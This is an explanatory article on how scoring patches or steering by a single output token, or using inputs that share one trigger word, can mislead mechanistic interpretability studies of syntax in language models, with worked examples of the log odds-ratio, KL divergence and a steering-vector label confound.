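# How single output tokens and trigger words mislead mechanistic interpretability

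## Background: mechanisms, minimal pairs and shortcuts

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Much of the earlier work on interpretability tried to explain why a model had made one particular decision. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), mechanistic work tries to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, and a good explanation should predict what the model will do even on arbitrary inputs.

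The experiments are usually much narrower than that. Researchers typically run a few hundred template sentences through a model and measure the result on one or two output words. A part of the network that only handles those words can then look as if it handles grammar. Understanding how this happens requires a rough picture of what the parts are and how researchers test them.

### Inside a language model

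A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text adjusts the model's internal weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The model may learn a rule for English verbs without anyone programming it in, or it may rely on associations between particular words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review the evidence and argue that a single model does both, using general mechanisms as well as crude word statistics.

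Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The stream carries information between layers but does no computing itself. Information about the input can affect the prediction only if it is in the stream at some position in every layer.

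Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the residual stream's contents at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Information about a sentence's subject can reach the position where the model predicts the verb only through attention heads.

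MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, also called feedforward blocks, process each position separately. Each block multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one common interpretation, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second holds what to add to the stream for each pattern detected.

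After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by a token's column gives that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each head and each MLP block makes a separate contribution to each token's score, for example one to the score of "is" and another to the score of "are".

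### One patching experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of these parts make English verbs agree with their subjects. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a set of 29 linguistic tasks for comparing interpretability methods, use pairs like this one:

- The author near the senators ⇒ is
- The authors near the senators ⇒ are

This is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study, here whether the subject is singular or plural. In both sentences, the noun closest to the verb is the plural "senators", so a model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "are" both times.

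Activation patching takes an internal activation from one of these inputs and puts it into the processing of the other. The input that the model is processing when the swap happens is the base input, and the one that supplies the activation is the source input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the general recipe. Applied to the pair above, with the singular sentence as base, it goes like this:

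1. Run the model on the source input, "The authors near the senators", and save its activations. One of them is the vector that a certain attention head outputs at "senators", the last word before the verb.
2. Run the model on the base input, "The author near the senators", and note the probabilities of the next word. A competent model prefers "is".
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite that head's output at "senators" with the saved vector. Everything later in the network now computes from the altered value. The weights stay as they were, and nothing undergoes training.
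4. Compare the next-word probabilities with those from step 2.

Suppose the swap lowers the probability of "is" from 60% to 20% and raises that of "are" from 5% to 40%. The head's output then carries information that affects the choice of verb. Researchers summarize this shift as a single score, often the log odds-ratio, and repeat the procedure for every head, block or position of interest.

Such a sweep maps where the relevant information is at each layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applied it to prompts in which the model had to complete "the student will be seen by the" with the subject of an earlier sentence, "linguist" or "actor". The swap worked at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers, so the network had moved the information in between to the position where it makes the prediction.

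Patching locates different parts of a model depending on the source of the activations. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from an Italian version of the sentence would locate the parts that register the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" would locate the parts that deal with the landmark. A positive result therefore concerns the difference between the two inputs, and it holds only for the kind of inputs the researcher tried. In the agreement pair, that difference is equally well described as singular against plural or as the token "author" against the token "authors".

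If patching one head's output shifts a score by 0.5, researchers tend to assume the shift would be the same whatever the other parts of the model were doing. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues that patching one site at a time generally cannot test this assumption. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the predicted interaction between two sites was more than ten times as visible when they were patched together as when they were patched separately.

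A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "the subject is plural", from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations correlate with the property, but the model may not use it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. Beckmann and Queloz recount a well-known case of steering in which researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet until the model described itself as the bridge.

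### Two grammatical patterns with many wordings

Agreement is a simple pattern. Much of the work on syntax inside language models concerns two harder ones.

In a filler-gap dependency, a phrase appears away from the place where a listener understands it. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, give the example "The bagel, I liked". The verb seems to lack an object, yet the sentence is complete, because "the bagel" fills the gap after "liked". For patching experiments one needs a minimal pair, and Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, use pairs of this kind:

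- The man knows who the teacher liked ⇒ .
- The man knows that the teacher liked ⇒ her

With "who", the object of "liked" has already appeared, so the sentence can end after the verb. With "that", the verb still needs an object, so a pronoun such as "her" can follow.

A negative polarity item, or NPI, is a word such as "any" or "ever" that needs a suitable context. The expression that supplies the context is the licensor. Another of Kumon and Yanaka's pairs runs:

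- The host will sleep if the guest eats ⇒ any
- The host will sleep while the guest eats ⇒ some

Here "if" is a licensor and "while" is not. Other licensors include "no", "only", superlatives such as "fastest", and question form. Linguists disagree about what licensors have in common. An early account held that NPIs need contexts in which a statement about a general class also applies to its subclasses, as "no student owns a dog" implies "no student owns a poodle". But questions license "any" without supporting this inference, and later linguists proposed finer distinctions among NPIs and their contexts.

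Both patterns make good tests because the same structure appears with very different words. Boguraev and colleagues study seven filler-gap constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". The filler can be "who", "what" or a full noun phrase, and any number of nouns and verbs can stand between it and the gap. They also vary whether the filler is a person or a thing, which requires changing "who" to "what" but, on the usual linguistic view, does not change the structure. A part of the network that handles the dependency itself should matter in all these sentences, while a part that responds to the word "who" should matter only in those that contain it.

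### Shortcuts

The idea that a system can give right answers for the wrong reason is much older than research on the internals of language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but don't transfer to harder or different conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed. It had learned to use location, which testing on any number of pictures with the old layout would not have revealed.

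A lexical shortcut is a rule that depends on particular words and gives the right answer on the data at hand without using the structure it appears to track. The classic example from text classification, though its models are now old, comes from natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise and so should have done no better than chance. On SNLI, a standard dataset, it got 67% right, while always choosing the most common answer would have got 34%.

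The reason was that crowd workers asked to write a contradiction often just negated the premise, so "nobody", "no" and "never" predicted the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) counted word pairs in inference data and found "nobody is" only in hypotheses labelled "contradiction". The full systems of 2018, which did see the premise, relied on the same cues. Of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retested on SNLI, the best scored 93% on items that the premise-blind classifier had got right and 73% on the rest.

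Newer systems still respond to these cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models on newly written inference items that could not have been in their training data, and all showed the same shortcut pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for rules that fail even on new data from the same source as the training data. Shortcuts work on such data, so they don't count as overfitting in this sense. Interpretability researchers use the word more broadly. They often say an analysis method has overfitted when its finding holds for familiar words but fails for others, which is what "lexical overfitting" means.

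### A shortcut in the model or an error in the method

A lexical shortcut is a property of the model being analysed. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes film-review classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". An analyst who traced such a classifier's prediction to the rating would have correctly identified a flaw in the model.

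Lexical overfitting is a flaw in the analysis, and it can occur even when the model has a fully general mechanism for agreement. Suppose an analyst looks for that mechanism using only the pair "author" and "authors", scored on "is" and "are". The search may find a late-layer component that raises the score of "are" in many contexts, including ones unrelated to a plural noun, or an early-layer component that detects the word "authors". The patch succeeds because both components affect the output. The analyst is wrong to conclude that either one computes agreement, but that error does not show that the model lacks a general mechanism.

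The structure may not always be there, however. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer attention-only transformers are collections of associations between adjacent words and "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier word makes a certain next word more likely after the current one. For example, an earlier "authors" could make "are" more likely after "senators". A larger model could well contain a head that does this for some common nouns, alongside other heads that track grammatical number in general.

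When the patch makes "is" fall and "are" rise, there are at least three explanations. The model may have a structural mechanism that the analyst has found, it may rely on the words, or it may have the structure while the analyst has found something that handles a word. With one trigger word and one output token, all three can give the same reading. Testing more sentences about authors, whether near senators, pilots or dogs, would not distinguish them, because "authors" still predicts "are" in every one. The analyst has to change the words that carry the contrast, for instance to "The keys near the cabinet have". If the result fails on the new words, further tests are needed to tell whether the problem lies in the model or the method.

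Kumon and Yanaka warn that using a single output word for each construction may lead researchers to a mechanism specific to that word, and may cause methods that involve training to overfit to it. Their dataset therefore uses several output words for each pattern where the grammar allows. For NPIs, they used only "any" and "ever", because no others fit all eight of the contexts they chose.

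## How a single output token misleads

If researchers score a patch by how much it shifts the model's output between "is" and "are", a claim about grammatical number assumes that the patch would also shift other singular and plural verbs. The score is the same whether or not this assumption is true, which is why researchers need to measure several output words.

### The log odds-ratio

The log odds-ratio (ODDS) of Arora and colleagues involves a base input b, whose correct next word is x, and a source input s, whose correct next word is y:

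ODDS = ln [ p(x | b) / p(y | b) × p′(y | b ← s) / p′(x | b ← s) ]

Here p is the intact model's probability, and p′ with "b ← s" is the model's probability when it processes b with an activation from s. The first fraction is the odds of the base word against the source word before the intervention, and the second is the odds of the source word against the base word afterwards. If the intervention changes nothing, the fractions multiply to one and ODDS is 0. ODDS increases as the intervention pushes the model further toward the source word.

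Suppose the base sentence is "The author near the senators", and that "is" has a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the patch. After the patch, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. ODDS is then ln (8 × 3) = ln 24, or about 3.2. This value covers only "is" and "are", so it isn't enough to show that the patched component carries grammatical number. The same two runs also give probabilities for "has" and "have", which fit the sentence just as well.

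| Next word (invented figures) | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| are | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| has | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| have | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| all other words | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The probabilities of "has" and "have" both double, because "is" and "are" together take up less of the total. The odds between "has" and "have" stay at six to one, so ODDS for this pair is ln (6 × 1/6) = 0. The patched model prefers the plural "are" to "is", but still prefers the singular "has" to "have". A component that carried the subject's number should have shifted the odds for both pairs.

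These figures would result if the patch lowered the logit of "is" by about 2.1, raised that of "are" by about 1.1, and left every other word's logit unchanged. The two changes add up to the whole score of 3.2.

If the component has no effect on "has" and "have", that doesn't prove it is crude, because the model might have a separate agreement mechanism for "be", which is a very irregular verb. Still, the finding would have to be narrowed from grammatical number to "is" and "are".

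### Why the unembedding produces this result

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by a total over the whole vocabulary. In a ratio of two probabilities from the same run, that total cancels, which leaves the difference between two logits. With h for the final vector and u for a word's column in the unembedding:

ln [ p(are) / p(is) ] = h · (u(are) − u(is))

The formula omits a normalization step that rescales the vector just before the unembedding, so h here means the rescaled vector. If h′ is the final vector after the patch, ODDS for this pair equals (h′ − h) · (u(are) − u(is)), which is the change in the final vector measured along one fixed direction. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same observation about the difference between two logits and count it as an advantage, because researchers can then split the score into contributions from individual components.

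Any component that writes along this direction scores well, whatever caused it to do so. Changes at right angles to the direction don't affect the score, even if they would have changed the logits of "has" and "have".

How much this matters depends on the layer. After a patch in an early layer, many heads and MLP blocks still process the altered value. A direction that encodes "the subject is plural" can make "are" more likely because later layers turn that information into a verb form. Little processing remains in the last layers, so a direction there can score well by encoding the word the model has already selected, without the information that led to it.

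*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured how late the answer becomes readable in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. It used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at each layer, and checked whether the top-scoring word was the right answer. On all five kinds of prompts, including sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") and opposites ("The opposite of hot is"), accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Yet a small network, trained to transform the stream before the unembedding, recovered 91% of the answers to the sequence prompts at layer 5. The network may have computed part of the answer itself, but the result suggests that the stream contained the information that determined the answer many layers before the unembedding could read it.

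Billa then made a steering vector for each kind of prompt by taking the average activation on prompts with one particular answer and subtracting the average on the rest. Adding it at the middle layer had no effect. In late layers, steering worked better the more the vector, multiplied by the unembedding, favoured the target word (correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models). Across 24 further sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

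Billa offers this as a practical guide to choosing a layer, but it is also a reason for caution about late layers. In layers where the answer can be read as a word, a one-word score responds most strongly, and it is hardest to tell whether an intervention carries the concept or only makes the word more likely. The pattern isn't universal. Steering toward refusal, which doesn't depend on one particular word, worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

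### Following one word through two sentences

The original ODDS suits "is" and "are" because each is wrong where the other is right. But both "any" and "some" can follow "The host will sleep if the guest eats". Replacing "while" with "if" permits "any" without ruling out "some", so the odds between them depend partly on how common "some" is after "eats", which has little to do with licensing. A component that only made "some" less likely would be credited with handling negative polarity.

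Kumon and Yanaka changed the score for this reason. Their version follows a single word through both sentences:

Modified ODDS = ln [ p(x | b) / p(x | s) × p′(x | s ← b) / p′(x | b ← s) ]

Let x be "any", b the sentence with "if" and s the sentence with "while". The first fraction is how many times likelier "any" is after the licensor "if" than after "while" in the intact model. The second fraction is the probability of "any" when the "while" sentence is run with an activation from the "if" sentence, divided by its probability when the "if" sentence is run with an activation from the "while" sentence. If patching has no effect, the second fraction is the inverse of the first and the score is 0. If patching transfers everything that affects the probability of "any", the two fractions are equal and the score is twice the logarithm of the first.

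For symmetric data the two versions agree. Suppose the dataset contains every pair both ways round, so that each sentence serves once as base and once as source. Adding up the modified scores for the pair and its mirror image gives the logarithm of one large fraction made of eight probabilities:

- above the line: p(x | b), p(y | s), p′(x | s ← b) and p′(y | b ← s)
- below the line: p(x | s), p(y | b), p′(x | b ← s) and p′(y | s ← b)

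Adding up the original scores gives the same eight terms on the same sides of the line, so the averages are identical. Kumon and Yanaka's filler-gap data are symmetric in this way. For negative polarity, they kept only the pairs in which x is the polarity item, so the modified score is a different measure there, and the sizes of the scores for the two phenomena are not strictly comparable.

The change introduces two weaknesses. The two probabilities of "any" now come from different runs, so the softmax total no longer cancels, and "any" can gain simply because another word became less likely. The score would also count a component that responds to "if" by raising "any" and "some" equally, whose effect the two-word version would have cancelled out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe both weaknesses in metrics that track only the correct answer. The modified score also still measures only one word,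 so a head that links "if" to "any" but has no effect on "ever" could score very highly.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

ODDS is one of several scores in use, and the choice among them can change which parts of a network look important. The evidence comes mostly from older, small models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three:

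- Probability: how much the patch changes the probability of the correct word.
- Logit difference: how much it changes the correct word's logit minus a wrong word's logit. Without rescaling, this is the same quantity as ODDS, apart from the sign.
- KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: how far the probabilities of all possible next words are from those in the intact run.

One of their tests used GPT-2 XL and prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They patched activations from the original prompt into a run on a different landmark, such as the Colosseum, and measured how much this restored the right answer. An influential earlier study had concluded that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject. Restoring MLP outputs at that token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring them at the subject's middle tokens when scored by probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when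 scored by logit difference. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead of swapping in another landmark, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last token had the larger effect by the first metric and the middle tokens by the second.

Scoring patches by probability can also miss attention heads that push against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified two such heads, and scoring by probability missed one of them. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of just 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching the missed head lowered it by 0.022, slightly too little to stand out from the other heads. Logit difference has no such floor, and scoring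 by it revealed both heads.

A head that raises the logits of all names would increase the probability of "Mary", but it wouldn't help work out who received the book. Subtracting the logit of "John" would cancel the head's effect, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference.

But the subtraction filters out only components that affect both chosen words equally. A head that raises "Mary" and leaves "John" alone still increases the difference, whatever the cause. The difference can also grow without any gain for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted prompt usually makes the model give the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that damages the model, bringing all words closer to equal probability, will lower the wrong answer's probability most and so improve the score. They advise checking each logit separately. In the invented example, about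 two-thirds of the 3.2 came from lowering "is".

KL divergence takes in every word, but it doesn't solve the problem because it compresses all the changes into one number. The patch in the table has a KL divergence of about 0.86. Suppose another patch changed "is" and "are" identically but also swapped the probabilities of "has" and "have", to 0.02 and 0.12. Its KL divergence would be about 0.95, hardly different, while ODDS for "has" and "have" would go from 0 to 3.6. Separate ODDS scores for the two verbs are therefore far more informative here than KL divergence.

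Automated searches have the same weaknesses because they use a metric to decide which connections to keep. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm that tries removing one connection at a time and leaves it out if KL divergence rises by less than a set threshold. On the "John and Mary" task, a version that used logit difference failed to find the heads that push against the right answer. The version that used KL divergence found them only when the threshold was very low. No metric was best on every task, and for completing Python documentation, the algorithm did best with the metric made for that task.

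### Why most studies use one-token answers

Sun (2025) notes in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that almost all mechanistic interpretability research deals with tasks whose answer is a single token. For example, in one of the classic tasks that Conmy and colleagues collected, the answer is a name, and in another the model must complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

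Researchers have good practical reasons to study single output tokens. One pass through the network predicts only the next token, so a one-token answer needs only one pass per patch, and its score corresponds to a fixed direction in the residual stream. Longer answers are harder to score. For example, it is unclear what to do when a patch changes the first token and the rest of the answer no longer makes sense. Researchers therefore choose materials that avoid this problem. Zhang and Nanda used only one-token names, and Billa used only one-token answers because the logit lens scores individual tokens.

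Newer work on larger models still relies on single output tokens. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures steering in Llama-3.1-70B by the change in one target token's probability, although it builds separate vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts.

A task with a one-token answer can have more than one acceptable answer. In another classic task, the prompt is "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and any two-digit number from 18 to 99 is a sensible continuation. Researchers scored the model by the total probability it gave those numbers minus the total it gave 17 and below. A component that only raised the probability of "18" could still contribute to this score, but it could not account for the rest of the range.

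For answers of several tokens, Sun proposes two measures, both based on KL divergence. Let P be the intact model's distribution and P′ the distribution after the intervention. Next-token patching adds up one term for each position i in the answer:

KL( P[token i | prompt, correct tokens before i] ‖ P′[token i | prompt, correct tokens before i] )

Suppose the answer to an addition problem is 123 and the model produces one digit at a time. The first term compares the predictions for the first digit, the second compares them for the next digit after "1", and the third compares them for the last digit after "12". Each comparison uses the correct earlier digits, even if the intervention would have made the model start with "2". The measure is therefore exact and takes little compute, but it is local, because it doesn't capture how a wrong digit would change the digits after it.

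Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire answers. For two tokens it comes to:

KL( P[t1] ‖ P′[t1] ) + the average, over first tokens t1 drawn from P, of KL( P[t2 | t1] ‖ P′[t2 | t1] )

Here the second term covers every first token the intact model might have produced, weighted by its probability, so the measure reflects how the tokens of an answer depend on each other. An exact calculation takes so much compute that in practice one has to approximate. Gemma has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the calculation would need a separate prediction after each possible first token, with the number multiplying again for every further position. Sun used the next-token version to study addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits.

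Longer answers make it harder for one word to account for the whole score, but it can still happen. If the first token largely determines the others, as "Durs" determines "ley", the later terms will be close to zero and nearly all of the score will come from the first term. This would be visible in the individual terms for each position but not in their sum.

### A steering vector that carried an answer label

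*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a real case in which steering appeared to correct a model's logic.

The task was a simple form of natural language inference with two labels. The correct label is "entailment" for a pair like "Alice is a friend of Bob" and "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "contradiction" for a pair like "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got over 99% of the entailment items right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

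To build a steering vector, Yuan and Vlachos took 100 contradiction items that the model had answered correctly with examples in the prompt, and 100 that it had got wrong. They subtracted the second group's average activation from the first group's at layer 13 of 16. Adding the vector only on contradiction items raised accuracy on them to 100%, apparently without side effects.

Success coincided with the output label, because the model always wrote "contradiction" in the first group and "entailment" in the second. The difference between the groups therefore includes the difference between the two words as well as any difference between good and bad reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound, and they expect it wherever a model's failures are concentrated in one class.

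The cross-rule transfer check applies the vector to kinds of items that the model already handles well and that use the same two labels. If the vector really improved reasoning, it should not lower accuracy on these items. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them. Testing on unrelated trivia would have missed this because neither label is a likely answer to a trivia question.

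The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label token reproduced the full improvement on contradictions, and adding it only during the reasoning produced none. This is the most direct evidence that the vector acted when the model chose the label.

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a simpler method, adding a constant directly to the logit of the desired label. The two interventions gave identical accuracies on three other reasoning datasets, but any two methods that force the same label on every item will get the same accuracy. Accuracy can also hide a change in every answer. On one of these datasets, the model scored 50% before steering by always answering "entailment" and 50% afterwards by always answering "contradiction".

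They explain this with the same unembedding argument. Adding a vector v to the residual stream in a late layer changes each word's logit by roughly the dot product of v and that word's unembedding column. If v points along u(contradiction) − u(entailment), steering amounts to adding a constant to the "contradiction" logit and subtracting it from the "entailment" logit. But they did not measure the angle between v and this difference, so they are inferring the alignment from the model's behaviour.

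The main test also rests on a single model with one billion parameters. Qwen, the other model tested this way, got only 45% of the entailment items right to begin with, too few for the test to apply. The results for weaker steering are inconsistent. According to the text, no strength restored the contradictions without ruining the entailments, yet the accompanying figures give 100% accuracy on the original task at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and 68% at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. Weaker steering might therefore have done less damage. The evidence is strong that this vector forced a label at a strength of 1.5, but it doesn't establish that every usable strength would do the same.

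Accuracy also collapsed when the vector came from a different dataset or a different method. A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI, a dataset with less artificial sentences, lowered accuracy to 35.4% on items that the model had handled well. A vector built by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, instead of by subtracting averages lowered accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

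Grammar experiments can have the same confound built into their design. One method Arora and colleagues tested sorts the training inputs by their output word and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. If every singular subject is paired with "is" and every plural subject with "are", the resulting direction can represent grammatical number, the two words, or a mixture. Distributed alignment search directly trains the direction to raise the source word's probability, and this can work to some extent even when the labels are arbitrary.

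Some suspected label preferences turn out not to exist. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A "yes" could have meant only that the vectors made the model more inclined to say "yes", or less sure of its answers. The paper therefore added the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no". "Yes" answers did not increase at the strength used in the main experiment.

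## How a single trigger word misleads

Scoring several output words doesn't help if every input depends on the same trigger word. For example, a researcher looking for the part of a model that handles filler-gap dependencies might use only sentence pairs like Kumon and Yanaka's "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there, and "The man knows that the teacher liked", which needs an object such as "her".

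The researcher wants to find what in the model marks an open dependency, where the sentence has a filler but its gap has not yet appeared. But "who" and "that" also differ in other ways. Here "who" is a pronoun that refers to a person, while "that" is a conjunction and refers to nothing. "That" is also much more common in English, and the two tokens have different vectors from the start. If every positive example has "who" and every negative one has "that", all these differences coincide perfectly with the presence of a filler.

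### What a patch transfers

Take the "that" sentence as the base and the "who" sentence as the source, and follow the difference through the network:

1. Before the first layer, the two residual streams differ only at the position of "who" or "that". Overwriting the stream there is equivalent to typing the other word, so it has the full effect however the model works.
2. The early layers add information at that position. Some of it may mark the word as a filler, but the original token vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A patch at this point transfers both.
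3. An attention head at "liked" takes information from the earlier position. It may pass on that a dependency is open, or only that the word "who" came earlier.
4. Later layers raise the score of the full stop and lower that of "her". They could do this by using the open dependency, or through a learned association between an earlier "who", a current "liked" and a full stop.

A head that copies "who" forward can therefore score as well as one that marks the dependency. As with "author" and "authors", changing the other words in the sentence wouldn't distinguish the two heads. Testing a second output word wouldn't either, since the copied "who" could also affect that word.

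### Adding other fillers

If the researcher replaces "who" with "what" and the head's effect disappears, the head probably responds to "who" specifically. If the effect persists, the head might still respond to question words in general, so the next test should use a filler that doesn't contain a question word, as in the cleft sentence "It was the boy that the teacher liked". That sentence is complete, while "It was clear that the teacher liked" needs an object. Both contain "that", so the word's presence can't explain a difference between them.

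The researcher can also keep "who" and change the sentence structure. In "The man knows who liked", the gap is the subject of "liked", so the dependency is already closed and the verb still needs an object. The table lists the expected effects of copying the output of three hypothetical heads at "liked" from one sentence into the other.

| Sentences in the pair | Copies "who" | Detects question words | Marks an open dependency |
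|---|---|---|---|
| knows who the teacher liked / knows that the teacher liked | strong | strong | strong |
| knows what the teacher liked / knows that the teacher liked | none | strong | strong |
| It was the boy that the teacher liked / It was clear that the teacher liked | none | none | strong |
| knows who the teacher liked / knows who liked | none | none | strong |

Kumon and Yanaka vary both sides of the contrast. They compare "who" with "if" after "wondered", "who" with "and" in relative clauses, "the man" with "clear" in clefts, and "the kid" with nothing in "Actually, the kid the guest hated". They argue that this variety prevents them from picking out a mechanism that responds only to "who".

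That is true only if one looks at each construction separately. Five of the seven example sentences use "who", so a head that scored 3 on those and 0 on the other two would still average 2.1. Kumon and Yanaka do compare the constructions one by one, but all the fillers in their examples refer to people. Boguraev and colleagues found that interventions worked better between sentences that matched in animacy, which *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) calls a "lexical boost".

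Negative polarity is harder to separate from particular words, because a construction often comes with its own trigger word. In the examples, conditionals have "if" and negated noun phrases have "no". If different attention heads matter for the two constructions, the reason could be the construction or just the word.

### How much of an activation is the word

A patch overwrites a whole activation, so it matters how much of that activation reflects the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this using words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They paired sentences in four ways:

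| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they took the activations inside the MLP blocks at the word being compared and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the activations mainly reflected meaning, those for two synonyms should be more similar than those for the two kinds of bank. The opposite was true in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. The tests covered 407 words, of which 251 had a usable synonym.

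Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the result as a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Suppose that sharing a word adds f to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds m, and sharing both adds f + m. Then R = (f − m) / (f + m), and the word's share of the total is (1 + R) / 2. For Llama-2-70B, R averages 0.45, so the word's share is about 73%. In the much smaller GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%.

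Reading order explains part of this. Most of these models process text from left to right, and in "the bank of the river" the word that settles the meaning comes after "bank", so the activation at "bank" can't depend on it. But two of the nine models, BERT and ELECTRA, use the words on both sides, and R stayed above zero in every layer of both. Its lowest value in BERT was 0.21, which still gives the word a share of 60%.

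Word identity also seems concentrated in a few directions. For each of 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word. They then found the directions along which these differences varied most. Removing 20 of these directions, under 1% of the total, cut R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. They also report that removal made uses of the same word slightly more similar and synonyms less similar, which is puzzling because it would widen the gap between the two similarities instead of closing it.

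Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whole sentences. Each test has an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but not its meaning:

- Anchor: People standing near a table with open pizza boxes
- Paraphrase: Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes
- Distractor: People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes

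A layer succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

d(anchor, paraphrase) < min { d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor) }

Random vectors would succeed about a third of the time, since any of the three distances could be the smallest. Rizwan and colleagues used 4,752 sets of image captions like these and 125,000 triplets about facts. For example, the distractor for "Justin Fleming was originally from" was "Andrew Durante is originally from". They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two embedding models, which developers train to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

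When a sentence's vector was the average over its tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off. When it was the last token's vector, the rate stayed flat or rose slowly through the middle layers and clearly improved only in the later ones. Instruction-tuned models matched their base versions up to about the middle layers and then succeeded more often. On the captions, failures remained common even in the upper layers. The embedding models were nearly perfect on the facts but did poorly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation had changed.

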